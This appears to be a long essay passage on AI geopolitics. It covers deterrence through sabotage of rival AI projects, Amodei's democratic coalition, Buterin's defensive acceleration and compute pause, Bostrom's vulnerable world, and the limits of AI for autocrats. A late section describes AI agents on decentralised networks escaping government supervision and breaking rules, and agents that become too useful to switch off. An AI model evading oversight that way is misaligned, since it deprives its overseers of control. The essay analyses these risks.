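The sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would find out what the rival was building, and then insiders or hackers might quietly spoil its training runs. If that failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually bomb the building or threaten other targets. Protecting a large project against this would be very difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that a project's total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. Even then, an insider could sabotage it.

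Such threats could easily start a war by mistake, so Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish attempts at dominance from ordinary AI services. They hope the standoff will eventually end, as growing wealth and better relations let countries develop superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work) slowly, under joint supervision, and with an agreement to share the benefits.

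Their proposal also includes strict controls on chips, but mainly to keep them from terrorists and small rogue states. They would encourage China to guard its own chips, much as the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China altogether.

The two strategies conflict over the size of the lead. Amodei wants democracies to be comfortably ahead, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think no superpower will accept a large disadvantage in AI. A three-year lead might itself provoke sabotage.

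Deterrence has problems of its own. It works only if states can find each other's projects and understand the threat against their own. Finding projects would become harder if developers learned to make powerful AI with far fewer chips. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But a government that blames its engineers for a failed run does not learn that its rival is willing to attack.

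Even successful deterrence would do little for people living under an autocrat. He wouldn't need superintelligence to read their messages, and foreign governments that sabotage only attempts at world dominance wouldn't stop him. Amodei wants a coalition strong enough to limit what autocracies do with AI, and he supports using democracies' intelligence services to weaken autocracies from the inside. This power to intervene inside autocracies is the best argument for predominance over deterrence, and it is also why predominance is so threatening to Beijing.

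### Repression at home and aggression abroad

A government can repress its own people without wanting to conquer anyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues describe states as competing mainly for security, because no higher authority protects them. If so, a state's official form of government may be a poor predictor of whether it will attack. They give two examples from democracies. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. If Chinese leaders care most about staying in power, a coalition that tried to weaken them from within could create some of the hostility it feared.

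One reply is that intentions can change, so a country that was hopelessly behind would depend indefinitely on the goodwill of whoever ran its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, accept that an opposing state with a decisive advantage would be a grave threat even if it never tried to rule the world.

The other reply is that an autocracy with powerful AI would do terrible harm even if it never invaded another country. That is true, but to protect Chinese citizens from their own government, democracies would need clear superiority in AI and a willingness to interfere. Rough equality might be enough to deter an invasion, since they would only need to be able to make it fail. This objection therefore weakens the case for dominating China much more than the case for keeping up with it.

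### Whether seeking a lead makes the danger worse

The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in detail against racing and name Amodei among its advocates. They first present the advocates' reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, although both would do better if they cooperated. The table gives one country's payoffs.

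| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 4 | 2 |

A country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. But if both race, each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because racing leaves less time for safety research and makes war more likely. This makes cooperation more attractive, but it doesn't remove the incentive to race, since a country whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Their argument therefore also depends on the claim that countries can influence whether their rivals race. If holding back makes the other side likely to do the same, the realistic choice is between both holding back (3) and both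 racing (1).

The incentive would reverse if a race were worse than losing. Suppose an uncontrolled race had a high chance of killing everyone, so its payoff was −5. A country that knew its rival would race should hold back and accept a payoff of 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that extinction may be much worse than an adversary's victory, but leaders may not agree. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and worry that officials would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

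A race could also end in a preventive attack. Amodei fears that an autocracy's AI might locate nuclear submarines, and an autocracy has the same reason to fear a coalition's AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a nuclear power that merely believes an enemy can find its weapons could become more willing to launch on ambiguous evidence.

In Amodei's defence, his plan doesn't fully match the critics' definition of racing. They define it as acting mainly to reach AGI before others, which implies avoiding rules that would slow a country's own developers. But Amodei wants mandatory testing of frontier models and a government power to block unsafe ones. He would gain time by slowing autocracies down, and he expects them to pursue powerful AI whether or not democracies do.

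That is a better reply to the charge of recklessness than to the charge of provocation. A country that is falling behind because it can't buy chips may feel just as threatened as one whose rival is speeding up. Export controls alone have not led China to attack American data centres, and Amodei thinks China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever the United States sells it. But nobody has yet had AI that threatened China's survival, so China's restraint is weak evidence of what it would do if someone did.

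### What would restrain the coalition

A coalition strong enough to contain every autocracy could also bully countries that had done nothing wrong. Its governments would answer to their own voters, who might not object, while people outside the coalition would have no vote. If their countries couldn't get chips, they would struggle to develop AI that could help them resist.

Amodei proposes safeguards at home, respect for each member's sovereignty, and membership open to any country that meets the coalition's standards. Open membership helps most if those standards are clear and fixed. If the leading members can change them at will, they can exclude a trade rival by calling its use of AI repressive. The commitment to sovereignty formally protects members from each other, but it doesn't protect countries outside the coalition.

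A better protection would be for several members to have their own frontier models, so that if one abused its power, the others could refuse to support it without losing their defences. If the United States trained all the best models and lent them to its allies, the allies could hardly expel it for breaking the rules, although Taiwan would have some leverage through its chip factories. Sharing chips freely, as Amodei proposes, would make it easier for allies to train their own models. More governments would then have to agree before the coalition could act, which would protect outsiders from abuse but could slow the coalition's response to an attack.

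## The case for defensive technology in many hands

People outside such a coalition would still depend on its restraint, however many members it had. Supporters of defensive technology want to reduce that dependence by making everyone harder to attack. The best known of them is Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, a network that keeps financial records without a central operator. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) complains that too many plans to save the world give a small group extreme power in the hope that it will use it wisely.

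He calls his alternative d/acc. The "acc" comes from effective accelerationism, a movement that celebrates rapid technological progress. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or "differential", which here means speeding up some technologies more than others.

### From easy defence to free government

The argument is that where defence is easy, a small community can hold off a much larger one without a big army or a strong ruler, so its members can govern themselves. Where attack is easy, no small community is safe, and Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, expects general war until the strongest rules. Or somebody may offer protection from the danger and then stay in charge permanently. New technology can make either attack or defence easier, so the choice of what to develop influences what kind of government people get. Buterin doesn't expect the pursuit of profit to lead to the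 right choices, so he wants people to deliberately speed up defensive technology, especially tools that work without a central authority.

Buterin's historical cases are mostly about geography. In Switzerland, the cantons (provinces) have a lot of power, referendums settle major questions, and many people don't know who the president is. He credits good political strategy and the mountains, which make the country hard to invade. He also mentions Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia, where communities without rulers stayed independent largely because of the terrain. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he adds Sarah Paine's contrast between maritime and continental powers. The sea protects an island from invasion but still lets it trade, which encourages openness and democracy. The Mongolian steppe had no such barrier,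 and people there expected either to conquer their neighbours or to lose to them.

These cases illustrate the argument, but Buterin doesn't count how often easily defended places became free. Japan is also an island country, yet the Tokugawa shoguns ruled it for over 250 years and tightly restricted foreign trade. Medieval castles made defence easy too, but mainly for the lords who owned them. Buterin says he wants defence like Switzerland's, not the kind castles gave lords. Easy defence therefore supports freedom only if ordinary people control the means of defence, which is why he cares so much about decentralisation.

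The cases also involve different enemies. The Alps kept foreign armies out of Switzerland, while the hills of Zomia kept people out of reach of nearby states that wanted to rule them. Zomia is closer to the situation of someone threatened by their own government, but its people needed somewhere to go. Buterin fears that AI will leave no such place. He quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", about how rulers of large empires lacked the reach and attention to control everyone. In 2023 OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and he worries that similar tools could let a five-person board control a country. People who think AI favours authoritarian rule share this fear, but Buterin hopes that the right tools can prevent such control.

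### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defence into four categories. In the physical world, he separates large threats, such as missiles, from microscopic ones, such as viruses. In the digital world, he separates cases where people can easily agree on who the attacker is (cyberdefence) from cases where they can't (information defence).

One of his examples of cyberdefence is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets someone prove a claim without revealing anything else. A website could check that each visitor is a different citizen of a country without learning who any of them are. This would keep out a spammer with 10,000 fake accounts, and the police would have no list of names to seize.

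For biological defence, Buterin wants cleaner indoor air, early detection and vaccines that people can make locally. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If air filters halve this to 1.5, and people who wear masks or stay home when they test positive cut it by another 40%, it falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks without anyone ordering a lockdown. In the interview, he also imagines a plague in which each infected person infects 18 others. Defences would then have to prevent more than 94% of infections, so early detection would matter much more.

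For physical defence, he thinks people underrate infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so villages with their own solar power and food production would be safer. He also praises Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected after Russia's invasion. Starlink reduces the need for cables on the ground, but a single company runs it, so it meets only half of his test.

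His main example of information defence is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts. The algorithm favours notes that people across the political spectrum approve of, so a note with 200 approvals from both left and right could beat one with 1,000 approvals from the left alone. This avoids appointing an official to decide what is true.

### If mass destruction became easy

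In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Bostrom (2019) asks what would happen if defence couldn't keep up. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn might contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Fortunately, a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough. No government could collect all the glass and batteries in the world, and the method would stay secret only until other physicists worked it out.

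Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to destroy a city and could not be deterred by any punishment. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000. Persuading half of them to give up the idea would not help much, since 4,000 would remain. He suggests that halving their number might reduce the risk from a new weapon by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether it would take thousands of users or just one to devastate civilisation with it.

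Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least 15% of the world's population dying, or global GDP falling by more than half for more than a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from carrying out a serious crime, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have a wide range of motives.

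He argues that a general solution would need both preventive policing, to catch attackers before they act, and global governance. In his most extreme example of such policing, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers investigate what it flags. He estimates that if this cost $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of global GDP. Global governance would be needed because a plague released in one unmonitored country could kill people everywhere, and because monitoring citizens doesn't stop states from attacking each other.

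Waiting until the danger is obvious might not work, because a system like this would take years to build, and a blogger could in an afternoon explain a new way to cause mass destruction. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, although he recognises that having it would make oppression more likely.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He doesn't conclude that the world should build this system, since it could help despots prevent rebellions, and a bad world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

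### The conditional that both accept

Buterin and Bostrom both accept that if attack becomes easy, there will be strong pressure for central control. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Buterin expects someone to use the danger to become a permanent protector. They disagree about whether people can keep attack from becoming easy.

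In 2002 Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and Buterin describes d/acc as a rebranding of this idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. But Bostrom thinks this strategy won't be enough if some weapon keeps its advantage even after every possible defence has matured.

A single cheap weapon with no adequate defence would prove Bostrom right, and Buterin's list of promising defences doesn't rule one out. Still, defences don't have to be perfect. Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack each year and defences stop 90% of them. If each of the remaining 100 destroys a city, civilisation can't last long. But if each starts an outbreak that clean air and quick testing soon contain, people can live with the danger and have much less reason to accept cameras around their necks. Limiting the damage from each attack can therefore protect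 freedom as much as preventing attacks does.

Buterin also argues that central authorities often cause the disasters they are supposed to prevent. He says that government-funded research may have started the Covid pandemic, which scientists still dispute, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. A world authority could impose mistakes like these on everyone. That is a good reason to fear central control, but it doesn't show that people could survive without central control if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass and a battery.

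### Telling defensive tools from offensive ones

Speeding up defensive technology requires knowing which technologies are defensive. Buterin admits that some are hard to classify, and that a technology's role can change over time. He compares defence to freedom, which is still a useful idea even though people disagree about whether high taxes reduce it or the welfare they pay for increases it.

A more serious objection, from the blog The Course Correct, is that the offence-defence balance varies between conflicts as well as between domains, depending on who is attacking whom and for what. The blog illustrates this with three imaginary countries.

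Countryland would have to spend three times as much to attack Nationplace as Nationplace would spend on defence. Nationplace would need to spend only a sixth as much to attack Countryland as Countryland would spend on defence. Multiplying the two ratios gives 3 × 1/6 = 1/2. Because this is below one, both countries have some reason to prefer attack. Countryland then builds huge walls along its borders, which raise the second ratio to 1 and the product to 3, so defence now has the advantage between these two countries.

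But a third country, Stateground, secretly has biological weapons, which it hasn't yet used against Countryland because the disease might spread back across the border. The walls reduce that risk, which makes an attack much more attractive, and the balance between Countryland and Stateground falls to 1:50. The geometric mean of the two balances is √(3 × 0.02), or about 0.24, so attack is now favoured overall. The Course Correct accepts that this may not be the right way to combine the balances. Even so, the walls that made one war less likely also made another more likely.

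This objection applies best to defences that protect only one side. A secret vaccine could work like Countryland's wall, letting a government release a disease without endangering its own people. A vaccine that anyone can make would also protect the government's targets. Publishing a defence can therefore make it more reliably defensive, which supports Buterin's preference for open designs. The Course Correct also grants that the defender is easy to identify when the attacker is a lone terrorist, but argues that preventing wars between states depends more on diplomacy than on inventions.

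Buterin is wary of military technology. In 2023 he could see how American weapons helped Ukraine, but he didn't want to assume that the country with the best weapons would always be on the right side. His best examples, such as clean air, would be hard to use against anyone.

### Defence for dictators

Autocrats can use defensive tools too. Secure software protects the secret police's files as well as a dissident's phone. Buterin prefers tools that don't need a central authority, which excludes a national surveillance system but can't stop a government from using tools meant for citizens.

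Some tools do help citizens more than their rulers, such as private messaging for people who have to hide from the police. Buterin had hoped for a future that the economist David Friedman predicted, in which governments watch more and more of the physical world but cryptography keeps life online private. He now thinks this is far from guaranteed, partly because more websites require people to log in. Bostrom points out the deeper problem that encryption is useless against a camera that can see the screen and keyboard. Defensive technology therefore offers more to people in free countries, who could use it to avoid the emergencies that lead to mass surveillance, than to people whose ruler already has cameras everywhere.

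### Who builds the defences, and who pays

A family can buy an air filter, but monitoring a city's sewage for new viruses requires organisations to collect samples and make testing equipment. Buterin would let many people analyse the results so that no government could hide an outbreak. Central bodies would then have a role in defence without controlling the information.

Such defences are public goods, which benefit people who haven't paid for them. In the 2024 interview, Buterin said that many useful biological defences would need no authoritarian measures and perhaps $5 billion of government money at most, yet they weren't happening. The open designs he prefers make the problem worse, because it is harder to profit from something anyone can copy. Balvi, an organisation that funds open research against airborne diseases, got its money from an accidental windfall in the cryptocurrency Shiba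 Inu, which others are unlikely to repeat.

Buterin has worked on several ways of funding public goods, including quadratic funding, which adds money from a shared pot to people's donations and favours projects with many supporters. In the simplest version, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give £1 each, the project gets (100 × √1)² = £10,000. If one person gives £100, it gets (√100)² = £100. In practice, the totals have to shrink to fit the pot. Critics say quadratic funding becomes a popularity contest, in which obscure software that thousands of programs rely on may get nothing.

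His newer proposal, deep funding, asks jurors to compare two projects at a time because people are bad at judging overall value. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. AI models estimate how the jurors would judge projects they haven't looked at, and the models that best match the jurors' answers get the most weight in the final result. These methods could divide money more sensibly, but somebody still has to provide the money.

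The essay *cognitive assets and defensive acceleration* proposes that AI developers devote a significant share of their AI systems' work to defence. This could help a lot if AI did most research. But the developers would then choose which defences to build, and they are among the people whose power defensive acceleration is supposed to limit.

### Whether spreading AI arms attackers

If many people have powerful AI, some of them will be dangerous. Buterin criticises people who want to decentralise AI without caring about defence, since this could lead to a catastrophe or to a ruler who promises to prevent one. But he doesn't think restricting AI can work for long, because he expects that whatever is possible on a supercomputer today will probably be possible on a laptop in five years. Attackers will eventually get the capability, so defences need to be ready by then.

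Buterin is also unsure that many AI developers would remain roughly equal. The largest program's share of Ethereum's network fell from over 70% to under 45%, but he emphasises that this took deliberate effort by the community to keep any one program from dominating. AI that improves itself might pull ahead too quickly for anyone to respond.

Even so, Buterin prefers this risk to letting one developer win. In late 2026 he criticised "Plan C", under which safety-minded laboratories would get ahead of less trusted developers and then push for a worldwide halt. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he argued that this could deepen mistrust among the competitors, and called for more widespread defences and wider access to open-weight models. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that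 he also proposed international oversight. Open-weight models would let defenders work without a big company's permission, but they would give the same freedom to any of Bostrom's 8,000 people who could use them to build a weapon.

### Liability and a pause button

The objection Buterin found most compelling was that clean air and secure software could take decades to spread, whereas some AI safety researchers expected AGI in three years and superintelligence three years later. He responded with two proposals for slowing the dangers.

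The milder one is to make people legally liable for harm that AI causes. Buterin would start with users, because they decide how AI is used and liability would encourage them to choose AI that stays under human control. Since many users couldn't pay for a disaster, he would also include the companies that build AI or offer it as a service. His most unusual idea is to hold people liable if an AI system hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give a laboratory that owns a machine for making DNA a strong reason to secure it.

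Legal liability might get private companies to pay for defences that the public needs. But a small clinic with old computers could go bankrupt over an attack it couldn't realistically have stopped, and even a huge company couldn't compensate the victims of a global pandemic. Buterin also concedes that lawsuits wouldn't restrain armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

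If liability wasn't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by about 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it run only if three major international bodies, at least one with no ties to the military, all signed an approval every week. The same signatures would unlock every machine, so the bodies couldn't shut down one country's data centres and spare another's. Amodei would deny chips to autocracies, whereas Buterin thinks any limits should apply to everyone equally.

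The plan has weaknesses. A country that makes its own chips could leave out the lock, so inspectors would need access to its data centres. Any one of the three bodies could also threaten to withhold its signature to win concessions. In the 2024 interview, Buterin warned that enforcing a pause would probably take something close to global government, and that people would try to seize that power for other purposes. His later design reduces this danger by exempting personal computers and making it hard to single anyone out. It is still a limited form of the global governance that Bostrom thinks may be necessary, but it controls computers without putting people under surveillance.

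Buterin has since supported a more gradual slowdown as well. Frances (2026) reported in *Crypto Bubble Check* that he argued in November 2026 that little would be lost by building data centres more slowly. Better algorithms would let existing data centres do in four years, or sooner, what bigger ones could do in two. Each year of delay in AI would delay science by much less than a year, because many other things slow research. Meanwhile, people could strengthen their defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Attackers would benefit from the better algorithms too, so the delay would help only if defenders used it to put those protections in place.

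## The case that AI gives autocrats no lasting advantage

People who think AI gives autocrats no lasting advantage doubt that it will help them as much as Buterin expects, or expect the help to wear off. Some argue that dictators will train their AI on misleading data. Others think open societies will use AI more widely, or that new technology rarely upsets the balance between attack and defence for long. These arguments don't depend on one another. Buterin expects AI to help rulers extend their control unless people deliberately prevent it, so he wants to buy time for defenders.

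### What frightened people leave out

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that centralising information, the main handicap of dictators in the twentieth century, could become an advantage for them with AI. The political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) disagree in *Spirals of Delusion*. A democratic government can learn from elections, newspapers and protests when a policy is failing, but a dictator suppresses these signals, and his officials have good reason to hide bad news. China built an online system for reporting new diseases after the SARS outbreak of 2003. When a new virus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials didn't use the system and punished the doctor who first raised the alarm.

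AI trained on what people say and record in a dictatorship will miss what they leave out. Suppose 1,000 people each post once about the price of bread, and 400 of them are angry about it. In a free country, the data would contain 400 complaints. In a dictatorship, 360 of the angry people might post something approving, and censors might delete 35 of the other 40 complaints. That leaves five complaints among 965 posts, so an AI system trained on them would estimate that about one person in 200 is angry, when the true figure is two in five. Collecting a thousand times as many posts would not help, because the share of complaints would stay the same. The censors could keep the deleted posts and add them to the training data, which would raise the estimate to one in 25, but they would still have no record of what the other 360 angry people think.

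The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem. To test it, he scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, using a Chinese social media company's own model for judging political sensitivity (Farrell 2023, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*). Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that AI censors less accurately where there is more repression, especially during political crises. More data of the same kind barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people could write more freely, did.

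Autocrats may therefore depend on free countries to know what dissent looks like. One of Farrell's readers compared this to an old joke in which communism conquers the world, but the Soviets keep Finland capitalist so that they know what things should cost.

Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, argues in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) that foreign data has limits as a tool for Chinese censors, because people in China use puns and coded phrases that are less common on Western platforms. Censors therefore still need human reviewers for ambiguous posts, he says. During the 2022 protests against Covid restrictions, people held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words for software to find.

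A ruler can reduce the problem by censoring less. According to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), information threatens a ruler mainly when it leads people to expect that others will act with them, and criticism alone is less dangerous. The ruler could leave complaints about bread prices online and delete only calls to gather in a public square. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that the Chinese state does something similar, using the internet to learn what is happening while preventing it from becoming a tool of liberation.

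The missing data also matters less for some tasks than for others. A ruler who can't measure public opinion may still learn a lot about particular people. *AI-tocracy* tests an automated censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company and finds a notable gap between the system's decisions and those of human censors. But it concludes that the system's main strength is profiling users on a large scale.

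It is also unclear how much a regime needs to know to stay in power. Another of Farrell's readers pointed out that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 and has managed with informants and reports from local officials. Bad information probably leads to bad policy, but a regime can survive a lot of it.

### Too many suspects

Even with good data, a ruler looking for a few dangerous opponents would get many false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, imagine a system that is 99% accurate in a population where one person in 10,000 is a real threat. Among a million people, it would catch 99 of the 100 threats but also flag 9,999 innocent people, so only about one in 100 flagged people would be a threat.

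If the government demanded stronger evidence before flagging anyone, it would miss more of its real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They argue it will persist however good AI gets, because opponents are rare, people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials manipulate the numbers.

Their claim that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic is too strong. If a better system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, there would be about 100 false alarms, and half of the people flagged would be real threats. An AI interviewer could achieve the same as a second check, by questioning everyone on the first list and clearing 99% of the innocent people. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A translator who reads foreign news for her job, for example, might look suspicious to both.

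The dilemma also arises only if a ruler cares about false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian give a good reason why he should, which is that punishing innocent people teaches everyone that obedience won't keep them safe. But a regime that fails to predict an uprising can still crush it. They also describe how Iran's government survived the huge protests of January 2026 through extreme violence, after its street cameras had failed to keep people at home.

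### If AI understands people better than officials do

The information problem has two causes, and better AI would probably help more with the first, which is that officials distort information before it reaches the ruler. An AI system that read hospital records and electricity use directly would make it harder for a mayor to hide an epidemic or report a factory that doesn't exist. The mayor could still tamper with the records, and developers who feared the ruler might train the system to flatter him, but far fewer people would have a chance to distort the information.

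Ordinary people would be a harder problem. Someone who lies to a police officer will also lie to a chatbot that reports to the police. But a very capable system could compare her answers with her purchases, movements and messages, and it might infer opinions she had never expressed, as Amodei fears. Its developers could also train it on text from all over the world, so it would learn from more examples of dissent than a censor trained only on Weibo and be better at guessing what a new pun meant.

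AI has become much more capable since Yang's experiment, which dates from 2023 or earlier. The research organisation METR estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the length of software and research tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every three months since 2024. These tasks don't test how well AI reads people's loyalties, but the progress is a reason not to assume that the weaknesses of older censorship models will last. Still, as recently as March 2026, Law described a system that relied on human reviewers.

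Some things would remain hard to predict even with far better AI. Someone who dislikes the government may not know whether she would join a protest until she sees how many others have. A ruler could know every citizen's grievances and still misjudge which small incident would set off protests. The information argument is therefore a good reason to expect that autocrats will sometimes be surprised, but a weaker reason to expect them to fall, particularly if automated police can respond within minutes.

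### How widely a society uses AI

A country can invent a technology and gain less from it than a country that uses it more. Suppose one country's AI makes a business 50% more productive, but only 10% of businesses adopt it. If all businesses are the same size, output rises by 5%. Another country's AI raises productivity by only 30%, but 40% of businesses adopt it, so output rises by 12%.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes this argument about great powers in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemical science, but the United States pulled ahead economically by spreading machine tools and mechanical engineering through many industries. Ding emphasises training many ordinary engineers who can apply a technology. On this view, having the best AI laboratory matters less than having thousands of companies that can use AI well.

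In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to be adopted slowly. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Adoption can move only as fast as people and organisations change. Similarly, factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around electricity, which took decades.

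Showing that wide adoption favours open societies requires a further argument. The best one is that people in those societies can try things without permission and report failures without fear. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that China requires major online platforms to register details of algorithms that could influence public opinion, and to update the filings when the algorithms change. Major updates can lead to security reviews. Rules like these could discourage companies from experimenting. But autocracies can also adopt technology quickly, as China did with mobile payments, and permits, lawsuits and unions can slow adoption in democracies. The quality of a country's engineering training may matter more than whether it is a democracy.

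The diffusion argument is relevant to competition between countries, because wide adoption makes an economy richer and a rich economy can pay for research and weapons. But a secret police force can use AI to read everyone's messages even if no business or hospital in the country uses it. An autocracy could therefore fall behind economically for decades while tightening its control over its own people.

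Evidence from 2026 supports the claim that adoption lags behind capability. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), up from 27% a year earlier. Adoption was growing quickly, but most large companies were not yet scaling up agents. These figures don't show whether open societies adopt AI faster than closed ones.

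This argument would be much weaker if AI could plan better than officials and managers. Adoption is slow largely because people have to work out how to reorganise a factory or a ministry, and such AI could do much of that work. Building robots and power stations would still take time. But the remaining delays might favour an autocrat, who could order every state-owned company to hand its decisions to AI while a democracy was still debating who should be liable for the AI's mistakes.

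### Whether technology upsets the balance for long

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that new technology rarely transforms the offence-defence balance, although people keep expecting it to. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers haven't taken over the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by a factor of about a million without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Between 1400 and 2013, the share of the world's population that died in war each year fluctuated widely but had almost no long-run trend.

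His tentative explanation is that attackers also have to defend. A country that conquers its neighbour must hold the territory, and hackers must keep their own computers secure. A technology that makes attack easier therefore helps the attacker but also makes what they hold harder to defend.

Critics replied that war deaths are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence. Deaths peaked in the First World War even though defenders had the advantage, because governments kept sending men to attack trenches. A stable level of harm can also hide a large change in the balance. During the Second World War, teams of brilliant mathematicians competed to protect or break Germany's Enigma code. Today anyone can download encryption that probably no government can break directly. People responded by moving their shopping and banking online, so there is now far more to steal.

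A more serious reply is that long-run averages can hide catastrophes. Annual deaths in Tabarrok's data range from roughly one to 100 per 100,000 people, which is 80,000 to eight million deaths a year in a world of eight billion. The trend could stay flat while a new weapon killed millions before anyone found a defence. There is also little data on biological attacks from which to judge rare disasters, since genome sequencing had been cheap for only about eight years when Tabarrok wrote.

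If a loss is irreversible, it doesn't matter whether the balance would later have recovered. If the chance of a war or plague that ends civilisation were 0.5% each year, the chance of surviving 600 years would be about 5% (0.995⁶⁰⁰), so six centuries of survival are evidence against a risk much higher than this. But a risk of 0.5% a year still adds up to about 39% over a century. The record is even less reassuring than this calculation implies, because nobody would be around to study it if civilisation had ended. The same reasoning applies to a permanent dictatorship, which would need to arise only once.

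Tabarrok's argument is most useful against confident predictions that AI will let one country conquer the others. It applies less well to a government and its own citizens, because the citizens may never get comparable AI. It also depends on both sides having time to adapt. If one side's AI could design and test new weapons in weeks while the other side's officials took years to respond, the balance might recover too late to help the slower side. Between countries with similar AI, the balance would be more likely to recover, as it has in the past.

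### AI agents that don't fear the police

Autocrats may also struggle to control AI agents. Dictators rely heavily on fear, but an AI agent has no family to threaten or career to lose. The legal scholar Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that punishment can neither motivate nor deter autonomous AI. Some agents already operate on decentralised networks that let them control money and computing resources without a central operator, which makes them harder for a government to supervise. Veitch thinks authoritarian states are as exposed as democracies, just as even the strictest government can't stop polluted air from crossing its border.

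An AI agent could break a regime's rules without having any political aims. A trading agent might violate currency controls by moving money abroad for higher returns. A tutoring agent built on a foreign model might answer a student's question about a banned book.

A ruler can still enforce his rules in other ways. He can jail an AI agent's owner or a student who uses it, which would make most people careful about which agents they used. He can also order developers to retrain the agent. Retraining may control an agent more completely than fear controls a citizen, who can obey in public and keep her own opinions. Neither method works well if the agent runs abroad and he can't identify its users.

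The problem would be worse if AI could plan better than officials, who might then not notice an agent breaking the rules until it had become too useful to switch off. A ruler could use other AI systems to watch it, but he would then have to trust those. He might therefore keep the most capable agents out of the police and the army, which would leave him partly dependent on people.

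## Cyberattack and cyberdefence when both sides have AI

Computer security offers the most direct evidence on whether AI upsets the balance between attack and defence, because both sides already use AI to search for flaws in software. Large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider steal data or take over a machine. An attacker can use such a flaw to break in unless a defender finds and repairs it first. Security researchers call a flaw that the software's developers don't know about a zero-day, because the developers have had zero days to fix it. Better AI will help both sides find more flaws, and it isn't obvious which side will gain more.

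### Why attack can gain first and defence later

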